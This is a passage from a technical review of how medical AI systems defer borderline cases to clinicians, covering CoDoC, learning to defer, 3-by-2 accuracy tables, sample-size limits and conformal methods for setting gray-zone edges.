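| Gray zone, edges at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Gray zone, edges at 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was less accurate than a radiologist, but the two combined were more accurate than either alone with the chosen gray-zone edges. This is possible because the AI performed much better on the exams it did not defer, with an AUC of 0.982 compared with 0.951 on all exams.

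The table also suggests that the radiologists found the deferred exams hard. If the upper edge kept its 98% specificity at the new sites, the AI ruled in 2% of healthy women and deferred 35%. The remaining false alarms, 3.7% of all healthy women, then came from the radiologists. Their false-alarm rate would have been about 11% inside the gray zone and between 4% and 5% outside it. A hospital that used the radiologists' average of 6.6% for b would overestimate the benefit of deferral.

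This study included only cancers that screening had detected. Cancers that both radiologists missed were not in the data, so they counted neither as detections by the AI nor as misses by the radiologists. Vara, which developed the AI, funded the study.

### How CoDoC sets its edges

Google's CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) replaces the search with a calculation. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. CoDoC is an add-on to an existing AI. For each past case, it needs the AI's score, the clinician's verdict and the true diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy, but it doesn't need the images or access to the model.

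The true diagnosis and the clinician's verdict divide the past cases into four groups: diseased patients the clinician caught, diseased patients the clinician missed, healthy patients the clinician cleared, and healthy patients the clinician called diseased. For each group, CoDoC estimates a smooth curve showing how the AI's scores are distributed. With each curve scaled to the size of its group, the heights of the curves at any score give the a and b of the previous section. For example, a is the height of the "missed" curve divided by the combined height of the "missed" and "caught" curves.

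The user then picks a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity, which leaves 1 − λ for specificity. The advantage function gives the weighted gain from letting the clinician decide at a particular score. If the score is below the AI's single cut-off, the AI would say "negative", so the clinician can only add positive verdicts. Above the cut-off, the clinician can only remove them. The advantage of deferral is therefore

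- below the cut-off, λ × (share of diseased patients who have this score and whom the clinician catches) − (1 − λ) × (share of healthy patients who have this score and whom the clinician calls diseased)
- above the cut-off, (1 − λ) × (share of healthy patients who have this score and whom the clinician clears) − λ × (share of diseased patients who have this score and whom the clinician misses).

The gray zone consists of all scores where the advantage is positive. This is Pauker and Kassirer's rule for a free test, except that the clinician's error rates can vary with the score.

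For the two-curve test, suppose the single cut-off is 1 and λ is 0.5. Suppose also that the clinician misses 20% of diseased patients and calls 10% of healthy ones diseased, whatever the AI's score. The advantage is then positive for scores from −0.04 to 1.75. The table rounds the lower edge to 0 and shows, in percentage points, what would change if the clinician decided the cases in each range.

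| Score | Share of diseased patients | Share of healthy patients | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 2% | 50% | +1.8 | −5.0 |
| 0 to 1 | 14% | 34% | +10.9 | −3.4 |
| 1 to 1.75 | 24% | 12% | −4.9 | +10.7 |
| above 1.75 | 60% | 4% | −12.0 | +3.6 |

Deferring patients with scores between 0 and 1.75 gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 91%. The AI alone reaches 84% on both, and the clinician alone has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If the clinician instead missed 40% of diseased patients and called 30% of healthy ones diseased, the zone would shrink to scores between 0.65 and 1.28. At a prevalence of 10%, the deferral rate would fall from 45% to 16%.

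At that prevalence, a weight of 0.5 makes a miss count nine times as much as a false alarm, because there are nine healthy patients for each diseased one. The zone is so wide because the basic calculation also leaves out the clinician's time. CoDoC lets the user penalize or limit deferrals.

### Why the curves need smoothing

A threshold search depends only on the cases where the AI and the clinician disagree, because the others give the same result whoever decides. A small dataset may contain very few of these cases. Suppose an AI has a cut-off of 0.5, and the clinician disagreed with it on only three women below that score, wrongly recalling a healthy woman who scored 0.20 and catching cancers that scored 0.34 and 0.41. If the gray zone starts anywhere between 0.20 and 0.34, both cancers are deferred and the false alarm is avoided, so all these lower edges look equally good. On new patients,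 a lower edge of 0.21 could defer far more women than one of 0.33.

Smoothing spreads each case over the neighboring scores, so the advantage changes gradually and crosses zero at a definite point. Dvijotham and colleagues chose the amount of smoothing on separate validation cases. CoDoC and threshold search gave nearly identical results with large datasets, but CoDoC did better on new patients in a New York dataset that had only 26 cancers for tuning. Smoothing can't replace missing data, so with so few cancers, where the edge falls still depends partly on how much smoothing the user chose.

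### Results on past mammograms

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from three sources. In the table, each cell gives sensitivity and then specificity.

| Exams | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC, set for sensitivity | CoDoC, set for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, deferral to one reader | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 72.6%, 91.8% | 64.4%, 96.5% |
| UK, deferral to double reading | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 71.0%, 95.1% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
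| US community center | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% | 56.9%, 87.5% | 50.0%, 91.2% |
| New York | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | none | 96.7%, 90.9% |

In the UK, two readers interpret each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred cases to this full procedure, it reduced reads per exam from 2.1 to 0.7. The preprint also reports a 25% drop in false positives, but the drop calculated from the specificities in its table is about 20%.

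The UK sensitivities are far below the German ones, probably in large part because the UK data count every cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months, including those that both readers missed. The New York sensitivities correspond to 29 and 26 of 30 cancers, so they are very imprecise.

The statistical tests counted a loss of less than 5 percentage points as "non-inferior", which is generous for screening. When CoDoC raised the sensitivity of UK double reading from 67.6% to 71.0%, specificity dropped by one point, which means about a quarter more false alarms. In Dvijotham and colleagues' table, CoDoC with a single reader had a sensitivity 3.2 points lower than double reading, so it found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers in the test. They still describe it as more accurate than double reading while using 15% of one reader's workload.

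The AI had not been trained on patients from the community center, and it was less accurate there than in the UK. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC still beat both the AI and the clinicians after tuning on only 40 local cases. In the full tuning data, 139 of 8,783 cases had cancer, so 40 cases picked at random would usually include one cancer or none. The 40 presumably included more, and a hospital that wants to repeat this would need to select extra cancer cases instead of sampling at random.

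All these results, like the German ones, are simulations based on past reads. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research "purely theoretical". For each case the AI would have deferred, a program inserts the verdict that a clinician gave years ago. This assumes that clinicians would read a case the same way if they knew the AI had deferred it.

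### What a score cannot show

In a study of tuberculosis screening, deferral helped some AI systems but not others. At three screening centers in Dhaka, Bangladesh, 23,954 people had a chest X-ray and a molecular test for tuberculosis. Five commercial AI systems and a group of three radiologists read the X-rays to judge whether each looked suspicious enough to justify the molecular test. Dvijotham and colleagues used data from half of the people to tune CoDoC and data from the other half to test it.

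With three of the systems, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone, without a significant loss of sensitivity. This required one read by a radiologist for every three or four people. With the two strongest systems, specificity also rose by almost 3 points, but sensitivity fell by 1.0 and 1.3 points. Raising the AI's own cut-off can produce much the same trade-off without a radiologist.

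Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better deferral rule could have helped. They allowed up to ten separate gray zones and chose the edges on the test cases themselves. This overstates performance, so the result is an upper limit for any rule based on the score. For the two strongest systems, even this limit was barely above the AI's ROC curve.

That is surprising at first, because if the cut-off suits the chosen weight, the AI's verdict for a patient right at the cut-off is no better than a guess, and any clinician who does better than guessing on such patients should help. Most likely, the radiologists had trouble with the same X-rays as the AI. This can't be seen in their average sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 62%, because those averages include the easy cases.

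Different kinds of patients can also have the same score. Among UK women over 70, the AI's specificity was much worse than the reader's. CoDoC had no information about age, but it deferred more of these women and recovered much of the lost specificity. It did not do better than the reader. If a 75-year-old and a 55-year-old have the same score, both are deferred or both are left to the AI, even if the clinician is better for one and the AI for the other. Separate gray-zone edges for each age group might help, but each group would need enough past cases to set them.

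### When shared mistakes help

Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, work out how overlap between the AI's mistakes and the radiologist's affects each edge of the gray zone. They find that automatic rule-out works better when the AI and the radiologist agree about diseased patients but not about healthy ones, and that the reverse is true for rule-in.

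When an AI only rules disease out and passes everyone else to a radiologist, the screening program finds a cancer only if the AI passes the exam on and the radiologist then recalls the woman. The AI therefore causes additional missed cancers only when it rules out ones the radiologist would have caught. Healthy women benefit from the double check because a false alarm requires both to be wrong, which happens least often when the AI and the radiologist raise false alarms about different women.

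If the AI rules disease in, its positive result is enough for a recall. A cancer is then missed only if both the AI and the clinician miss it, so fewer are missed when the two miss different cancers. A false alarm from either one also leads to a recall, so the fewest healthy women are recalled when both flag the same ones.

In formulas, for rule-out:

- sensitivity = 1 − AI's misses − radiologist's misses + shared misses
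- false-alarm rate = shared false alarms

and for rule-in:

- sensitivity = 1 − shared misses
- false-alarm rate = AI's false alarms + radiologist's false alarms − shared false alarms.

Misses are shares of all diseased patients, and false alarms are shares of all healthy ones. For example, a radiologist might miss 20% of cancers and recall 10% of healthy women. The AI in this example rules out 5% of cancers and 60% of healthy women at the lower edge, and rules in 60% of cancers and 2% of healthy women at the upper edge. The table covers each edge separately.

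| | Independent mistakes | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-out: cancers missed | 24% | 20% |
| Rule-out: healthy women recalled | 4% | 10% |
| Rule-in: cancers missed | 8% | 20% |
| Rule-in: healthy women recalled | 11.8% | 10% |

Mastrianni and colleagues prove the general result for the area under the part of the ROC curve that the combination can reach, using copulas, functions that join two score distributions with a chosen amount of correlation. When both edges of the gray zone are in use, the effects oppose each other, so there is no simple rule.

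The rule-out formula also shows that a lower edge by itself can't raise sensitivity unless the radiologist starts recalling more of the remaining women. The extra cancers found in the German simulation therefore had to come from the upper edge.

CoDoC automatically accounts for overlap between the AI's errors and the clinician's, because it uses the AI's score and the clinician's verdict for the same patient. A hospital that only multiplies their published error rates assumes that those errors are independent.

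### Mammograms from Sweden and Atlanta

The Swedish data, from the Karolinska University Hospital, were close to ideal for rule-out because the AI's scores correlated with the radiologist's decisions at 0.67 for women with cancer and only 0.07 for healthy women. Mastrianni and colleagues set the lower edge so that a commercial AI would rule out half of the healthy women, then recalculated the results for four breast-density groups. Specificity rose by 0.071 in the group with the least dense breasts, from 0.883 to 0.954, and by 0.043 to 0.053 in the others. Sensitivity fell by at most 0.002, which apparently meant one extra missed cancer in each of two groups.

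At Emory University in Atlanta, the AI was weaker than the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with about 0.85. The test set had 119 images with cancer and 271 without. When the AI ruled out half of the healthy images, specificity rose from 77% to 88%, but sensitivity fell from 76% to 70%. The AI ruled out 15% of the cancers, the radiologists alone missed 24%, and the combination missed 30%, so about 8% were missed by both. That overlap is larger than the 4% expected by chance, but the AI still ruled out many cancers the radiologists had found.

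Setting the lower edge much lower avoided the loss of sensitivity. When the AI ruled out only 10% of the healthy images, sensitivity stayed at about 76% and specificity rose by just over one point. A weaker AI can therefore rule out images safely, but it then saves little work.

Even the larger loss of sensitivity at Emory doesn't prove that the combination was worse, because a radiologist who recalls fewer women also misses more cancers. In the fitted models, the combination was better than the radiologist alone when at most about 15% of healthy images led to a recall. It is uncertain whether radiologists would work in that range if they no longer read the easy cases.

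### Clinicians who change

CoDoC learns clinicians' accuracy from old cases, but that accuracy can change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. In the two-curve example, if clinicians missed 20% of diseased patients at both times, this drop would narrow the gray zone from 0.23–1.71 to 0.48–1.64. At 10% prevalence, the best deferral rate would fall from 36% to 27%.

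CoDoC is a simple method from the field of learning to defer, in which a system learns from examples when to use the AI's verdict and when to ask an expert. The basic rule is to defer if the expert's chance of being right about a case is at least as high as the probability the AI gives its preferred answer. CoDoC uses only the AI's score. Other methods use the whole image, so they can also defer a case with an extreme score if it looks like one the AI tends to get wrong. Many of these methods train the AI and the deferral rule together, which Dvijotham and colleagues consider impractical for medical products because regulators often require a fixed model.

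Mou and colleagues made the deferral rule depend on the time and on the expert's recent results. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired during each day and recovered less toward the end of the week. The AI and radiologist together reached an average AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 under a rule that ignored time within the day. With a fatigue pattern from emergency departments, the average was 0.81, compared with 0.77. These gains are probably larger than a hospital would see, because the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead relates the expert's accuracy to the amount of work done so far.

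A hospital would often lack the expert's recent results, since a biopsy or follow-up can take weeks or years. In a separate test by Mou and colleagues on everyday photographs, withholding this feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points, because the system had already learned the usual pattern over time. But moving the gray zone's edges during the day has the same drawback as adjusting them to clear a queue, because equal scores can lead to different results. If the cause is fatigue, giving the radiologist a break seems a better first remedy.

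Hospitals also have more than one clinician, and not all of them are on duty at once. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses among the available experts and learns only from the one it consults. To keep learning about the others, it sometimes picks an option at random. That option may be a diagnosis rather than an expert, so a clinic could not use the method unchanged. Under the paper's assumptions, the upper bound on average excess loss per case falls in proportion to the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. Adding experts can also lead to underfitting, a failure to learn the training data well, which *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) addresses in systems that choose among several experts.

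Most of this work has not involved real clinicians. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes simulated readers as the current standard but uses 324 chest X-rays that several people had read. Its system can also choose whether the clinician sees the AI's advice. Simulated readers usually make mistakes at a preset rate, which in the study by Mou and colleagues depended only on the time. They are therefore no more likely to make mistakes on the AI's borderline cases than on other cases, which may make deferral look better than it is.

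### When a gray zone does harm

If the AI is more accurate than the clinician even on borderline cases, every deferral lowers the expected accuracy. Mastrianni and colleagues reanalyzed a Dutch study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They combined a radiologist of about median ability with an AI that ruled disease out, ruled it in, or did both. Each combination was more accurate than the radiologist alone but less accurate than the AI alone. The Swedish AI was also better than the radiologist, and when it ruled out only 20% or 40% of the healthy women, the combination generally did worse than the AI alone.

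All of these would count as successes in a comparison with the clinician alone. To find the harm, a hospital has to compare the clinician with the AI's single cut-off on the same deferred cases. In the original two-curve example, the zone from 0.5 to 1.5 contained 24 diseased and 218 healthy patients, for whom the cut-off alone would have produced 9 misses and 83 false alarms. A clinician who misses 40% of these diseased patients and calls 45% of the healthy ones diseased would make about 10 misses and 98 false alarms. The same clinician could still have an excellent record overall, since three quarters of the patients are outside the zone.

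The comparison needs many cases. If a clinician misses 10 of 24 diseased patients, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 61%. Pooling several years of reads narrows the range, but it also includes reads by clinicians who have left and reads from equipment the hospital has replaced.

Clinicians can also be worth involving for reasons other than accuracy on one disease. A radiologist looking for tuberculosis may notice a tumor that the AI was not designed to find. But if the aim is to diagnose tuberculosis more accurately and the radiologist can't do that, borderline patients need a different test. In Dhaka, lowering the AI's cut-off would have been enough to send them straight to the molecular test.

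## Testing a gray zone and reporting its results

Comparing clinicians with an AI on the deferred cases requires a complete count of those cases, which many published studies don't give. A test with three possible results doesn't fit the usual four-cell table, and researchers have handled the extra row in ways that give very different figures for the same patients.

### One group of patients, counted four ways

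*Toxoplasma gondii* is a parasite that stays in the body for life after infection and can cause severe disease if the immune system weakens. Hospitals therefore test transplant and blood-disease patients for antibodies to it. *Performance of seven commercial automated assays for the detection of low levels* (Douet, Armengol and colleagues, 2019) compared seven tests on samples from 354 such patients with low or undetectable antibody levels. The study used the Western blot, a more specific antibody test, to determine who was infected. One of the seven tests, Elecsys, has a gray zone from 1 to 30 units.

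| Elecsys result | Infected | Not infected | Share of patients | Risk of infection | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60 | 2 | 17.5% | 97% | 100 |
| Gray | 22 | 37 | 16.7% | 37% | 2.0 |
| Negative | 0 | 233 | 65.8% | 0% | 0 |

The six counts form the 3-by-2 table that Simel and colleagues proposed in 1987. Biswas recommends adding the three columns on the right. Four common ways of turning the counts into a sensitivity and a specificity give these results:

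| Treatment of gray results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 100% | 99.1% |
| Called positive | 100% | 85.7% |
| Called negative | 73.2% | 99.3% |
| All counted as errors | 73.2% | 85.7% |

Counting gray results as positive is accurate if doctors give all these patients preventive drugs, and counting them as negative is accurate if doctors do nothing. Neither is accurate for a laboratory that sends the 59 gray samples for a Western blot. Counting all 59 as errors gives a lower limit on accuracy, because clinicians could at worst misclassify all of them.

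If no further test is available, the table can help doctors choose between the first two policies. According to a formula that Biswas takes from Simel and colleagues, treating patients with gray results is worthwhile when the prevalence exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + (benefit ÷ harm) × likelihood ratio of a gray result). The benefit is from treating a diseased patient, and the harm is from treating a healthy one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, doctors should treat patients with a gray Elecsys result wherever more than about 5% of those tested are infected.

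The table can also show that a zone is badly placed. All 21 patients with a gray result on Vidas, another of the seven tests, were infected, so those results were not uncertain. Of the 82 infected patients, 51 tested negative. The manufacturer's gray zone was much too high for these patients, but the reported sensitivities, 12% with gray results counted as negative and 38% with them counted as positive, don't show that by themselves.

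### What coronary CT studies left out

A CT scan of the heart can show narrowed arteries, but some scans cannot be evaluated, often because of calcium in the vessel walls. In *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*, Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012) looked for studies that reported what happened to these scans. Only 26 of the 120 eligible studies gave enough information for a 3-by-2 table. Counting the unusable scans as errors lowered the pooled sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7%, according to the summary in the lead author's thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (Schütz, 2013).

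Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) analyzed the same 26 studies with a different statistical model and published all four counts in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*.

| Treatment of unusable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Called positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Called negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
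| All counted as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Counting all inconclusive results as errors has become standard advice in radiology. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends it along with the 3-by-2 table, and a later analysis of heart scans, *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, took this approach.

Ma and colleagues disagree. Scans may fail more often in patients with the disease than in those without it, or the reverse. But if failure within each group is unrelated to what the scan would have shown, the remaining scans in each group are a fair sample, and dropping the failures leaves sensitivity and specificity unbiased. In their simulations with 10% of results missing in this way, dropping them gave nearly correct values, while counting them as errors made both measures about 12% too low.

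This argument works well for a blurred scan but doesn't apply to a gray zone, where the AI withholds a verdict because of the score itself. Scores in that zone are the most likely to produce a mistake, so dropping those patients leaves a group that is unusually easy to classify.

### Why accuracy outside the zone is flattering

By widening the gray zone, a developer can make the AI's remaining verdicts almost as accurate as desired without improving the AI. The table shows this for the two-curve test on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The clinician misses 20% of diseased patients and calls 10% of healthy ones diseased, whatever the AI's score.

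| Gray zone | Deferred | AI's accuracy on the cases it decides | Missed by the whole system | False alarms by the whole system | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cut-off at 1) | 0% | 84% | 16 | 143 | 84% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 24% | 91% | 12 | 82 | 91% |
| 0 to 2 | 48% | 96% | 12 | 63 | 92% |
| −1 to 3 | 84% | 99% | 17 | 77 | 91% |
| Every score | 100% | none decided | 20 | 90 | 89% |

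The zone from −1 to 3 has the best value in the third column, but it defers 84% of patients, and the AI and the clinician together make 19 more mistakes with it than with the zone from 0 to 2.

Counting every deferral as an error, by contrast, understates performance. For the zone from 0.5 to 1.5, it gives a sensitivity of 69%, compared with 84% for the single cut-off. A gray zone scored this way can never look better than a cut-off inside it, however good the clinicians are.

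Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, recommend evaluating the AI and the doctors together. Their joint error rate is the number of mistakes the AI makes on the cases it decides plus the number doctors make on the deferred cases, divided by the total number of patients. They plot this rate against the share of cases the AI decides, and choose how much to defer by finding where the rate is lowest.

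The researchers tested this on ultrasound images of ovarian tumors from 3,652 patients at 20 centers. Surgery and microscopy had settled each diagnosis, and about 14 of the 66 participating doctors had assessed each case, so the researchers could simulate deferral to a doctor. On images from types of ultrasound machine that the AI had not been trained on, combining the AI with deferral improved the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, by about 4% over both the AI alone and the doctors alone, while using a quarter of the doctors' time. In every setting, deferring more cases eventually made the results worse. This happened at a higher deferral rate with unfamiliar hospitals and machines, so a hospital can't simply copy the best deferral rate from the developer's own tests.

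The best deferral rate also depended on how the AI estimated its certainty. On familiar data, one method did best when it deferred 40% of cases, and another, temperature scaling, did best when it deferred 5%. Temperature scaling adjusts the model's probabilities to fit observed frequencies. Its results on the usual measures were unimpressive, but it did best when combined with doctors. But the familiar test set had only 278 patients and the methods' summary scores were nearly identical, so this ranking could easily change with new patients.

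The F1 score weights misses and false alarms equally. A screening program that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should instead plot the number of false alarms plus 20 times the number of misses. The method is otherwise the same.

### What to report when the clinicians are unknown

A developer often has no verdicts from the clinicians who will receive the deferred cases. For a gray zone limited to, say, 20% of patients, Parmigiani (2019), in *The Fuzzy ROC*, shows the range of possible results by imagining an "oracle" who gets every deferred case right and a "saboteur" who gets every one wrong. Each one's sensitivity and specificity give a point on the ROC plot, and a line connects the two points. For the two-curve test with a gray zone from 0.5 to 1.5, the line runs from the oracle's 93% on both measures to the saboteur's 69%.

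Parmigiani's example is a gene whose activity helps to predict whether surgeons can remove nearly all of an ovarian tumor. The gene alone can't reach both 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It comes close when 20% of cases go to the oracle, but does little better than chance when the same cases go to the saboteur. Parmigiani suggests using any information about how often a person would be right to narrow this range.

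Researchers should report the deferral rate separately for diseased and healthy patients, because the proportion of patients with the disease is often far higher in studies than in clinics. The screening policy discussed earlier, with edges at −0.33 and 1.64, defers 35% of diseased people and 58% of healthy ones. Its overall deferral rate would be 46% in a study where half the participants have the disease, but 58% in a program with a prevalence of 1%. With both rates, anyone who knows the prevalence in their own clinic can calculate its overall deferral rate.

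Studies should also report missed cases as a share of all diseased patients and false alarms as a share of all healthy ones, counting the clinician's errors as well as the AI's. These rates then can't improve just because the AI defers difficult patients to a clinician who gets them wrong.

### How many patients each edge needs

The AI's true miss rate, the share of diseased patients it rules out, can be above zero even if a study finds no misses. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses among n diseased patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so a miss rate up to that size is compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Showing a sensitivity of at least 99% at the lower edge therefore takes about 300 diseased patients with no misses.

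| Misses in the study | Diseased patients needed to show 95% | Diseased patients needed to show 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

These sample sizes are minimums, and a good system will often fail the test. If the true sensitivity is 99.5%, a study of 299 diseased patients has only a 22% chance of finding no misses. Even with 1,049 diseased patients and up to five misses allowed, the chance of passing is 57%. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 299 diseased patients requires testing about 30,000 people, so studies usually add diseased cases. The study can still estimate sensitivity if the added cases resemble those the clinic will see, but researchers then have to recalculate the predictive values for the clinic's prevalence.

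The same calculation applies to the upper edge, where n is the number of healthy patients for specificity and the number of positive verdicts for PPV. For 95% confidence in both edges together, a study can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each, which raises 3 ÷ n to 3.7 ÷ n.

The toxoplasma study understates this uncertainty. When gray results counted as positive, Elecsys detected all 82 infected patients, and Douet and colleagues give a 95% interval of 100% to 100% for its sensitivity. But zero misses in 82 patients is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.6%. The other intervals also look too narrow, as if they were calculated from all 354 patients instead of only the infected ones. For the sensitivity of 73.2%, the published interval is 68.7% to 77.8%, but a calculation based on the 82 infected patients gives roughly 63% to 82%.

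In *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, a mammography system ruled out 290 women, none of whom had cancer. That result is still compatible with a cancer risk of about 1% after a rule-out. However, 40% of the mammograms in the dataset had cancer, far more than in a screening program, so the program's risk is better estimated from the share of cancers missed. The system missed none of the 400 cancers, which is compatible with a miss rate of 0.75%. If it had that miss rate and ruled out 48% of healthy women in a population with 1% prevalence, the risk after a rule-out would be at most about 1.6 in 10,000. The 1% figure would therefore greatly overstate the danger, provided that the program's cancers resemble those in the study.

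The researchers set the edge of the gray zone just below the lowest-scoring cancer in the same mammograms they used to test it, so the test could not show any missed cancers. On average, one new cancer in 401 would score below an edge chosen this way. Resampling the data can't fully reveal this risk, because no resample contains a cancer that scores lower than the lowest one observed.

The limit of 3 ÷ n still holds for this rule because the calculation already accounts for the chance that the lowest of n scores is unusually high. It fails once someone tries several edges or systems and keeps the one that looks best. If the 5% chance of error is divided equally among the candidates, choosing the better of two systems raises the limit for the 290 cases from about 1% to 1.3%, and choosing among ten edges raises it to 1.8%. Fanshawe and Vazquez-Montes suspected this kind of overfitting in a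 method with an uncertain middle zone for predicting the return of prostate cancer. The simplest solution is to test the edges on patients whose data were not used to choose them.

### Choosing edges with a guarantee

Conformal methods account for this uncertainty when setting the gray zone's edges. They need a calibration set of patients with known diagnoses whose data the developer didn't use to train the AI. They work with any model and make no assumption about the shape of the score distributions.

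In ordinary conformal prediction, the developer records the probability the AI gave to each calibration patient's true diagnosis. For a 95% guarantee, the program then finds the cutoff that about 95% of these probabilities meet or exceed. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with at least that probability. If the cutoff is 20%, a patient with a 10% risk of disease gets "healthy", one with a 90% risk gets "diseased", and those between 20% and 80% get both, which puts them in the gray zone.

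*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* describes the guarantee as a 95% probability that the list contains the true diagnosis. More than 5% of the AI's verdicts can still be wrong, because a list with both diagnoses always contains the true one, so all the errors fall among the patients with a verdict. If the system defers 40% of patients and its lists are wrong for 5% of all patients, 8.3% of the verdicts are wrong.

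In an experiment described on Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* page, researchers predicted from microscope images whether brain tumors had a mutation in the *IDH* gene, with an error limit of 5%. Standard conformal prediction was wrong on 9.6% of the tumors it selected as mutated. The lab's own method, StratCP, limits the average share of errors among selected patients, and it was wrong on 4.6%. For each deferred patient, StratCP lists possible diagnoses, calibrated only on patients it would also have deferred. The list could help a clinician choose among many diagnoses, such as the 39 eye conditions in another of the lab's experiments. It helps much less when the only options are "diseased" and "healthy", because it will often contain both.

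Conformal risk control limits the average of a chosen loss, such as the miss rate, as long as the loss can only fall when the zone widens. It adds one imaginary patient with the worst possible result. For missed cases, the lower edge has to satisfy

(misses + 1) ÷ (diseased calibration patients + 1) ≤ the allowed miss rate.

With 99 diseased patients and no misses, this gives 1 ÷ 100, which meets a limit of 1%. It takes a third as many patients as before because the guarantee is weaker. If many hospitals each set an edge this way, their average miss rate would be at most 1%, but about 37% of them could have a miss rate above 1%, and 5% could have one above 3%. With 299 diseased patients and no misses, only about 5% of hospitals would exceed 1%. A hospital that will use one set of edges for years probably wants the stricter guarantee.

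### Conformal triage

Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, offer that stricter kind for the predictive values. The user sets a minimum PPV and NPV, and the program finds the upper edge as follows:

1. Starting with the highest scores, it takes all calibration patients at or above a candidate edge and counts how many are healthy.
2. It calculates the highest error rate compatible with that count, at the chosen confidence level.
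3. If this rate is within the limit, it moves on to a lower candidate. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last edge that passed.

The same procedure, starting from the other end, sets the lower edge. Unlike the Safety-Aware ROC, this method leaves a margin for chance, and stopping at the first failure rules out trying more edges until one passes by chance.

The margin makes the gray zone wider than one based on the observed risk alone, although the difference shrinks with more data. Suppose a hospital will accept a 1% risk of disease after a rule-out, and 1,000 calibration patients score below a candidate edge. The edge is acceptable if 4 of them have the disease but not if 5 do, because 5 in 1,000 is compatible with a true risk slightly above 1%.

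Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on an AI that looks for bleeding and other serious abnormalities in head CT scans. They calibrated it on 3,000 scans and tested it on about 6,100 others from the same collection. They required predictive values of 90% for positive verdicts and 95% for negative ones, and they report that false positives fell from 233 to 8. They give the deferral rate as 14%, but their tables list 3%, 5% and 19% for three ways of combining the scores of a scan's slices.

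They also say the method met its targets at all settings on this collection, which the tables don't fully support. Two of the three ways of combining slices missed the 95% NPV target, reaching 94.2% and 94.7%, and they also missed the 96% and 97% targets. The third, a simple threshold, met every NPV target. The other two probably fell short because they had to be fitted to data first, apparently to the same 3,000 scans used for calibration. If so, those scans no longer represented new patients.

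On a second set of 827 scans, carefully labeled by a senior neuroradiologist, all three missed the 95% target, with NPVs of 87%, 89% and 94%. The calibration labels came from routine radiology reports, which probably missed some abnormalities, so the calibration patients seemed healthier than they were. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration patients and the new patient were equally likely to have arrived in any order. This assumption fails if the labeling, patients or equipment differ from those in the calibration set, so the edges of the gray zone still need to be tested on recent local cases.

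### An average can hide a group

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only the group it was calculated for. At a prevalence of 1%, a system that labels everyone healthy is right for 99% of patients, so it meets a 95% guarantee for patients overall while missing everyone who has the disease.

A separate guarantee for each class avoids this. The developer uses the diseased calibration patients to set the lower edge and the healthy ones to set the upper edge. With a 5% limit on each side, the gray zone is nearly the same as the one from the two-graph ROC with 95% limits, but the extra imaginary patient makes the edges slightly stricter. For example, with 99 diseased patients, at most 4 may score below the lower edge.

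The miss rate can still differ between groups of diseased patients. If a tenth of all cancers occur in women with very dense breasts, a system that misses 10% of those cancers and no others has an overall miss rate of 1%. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) addresses fairness in conformal prediction. A hospital can calibrate separate edges for each group, but each group then needs its own sample of diseased patients. Showing 99% sensitivity in five groups takes about 1,500 diseased patients, even if the system misses none of them, and most hospitals won't have that many. The next best option is to report each group's misses and number of diseased patients, so that readers can see where the evidence is thin.

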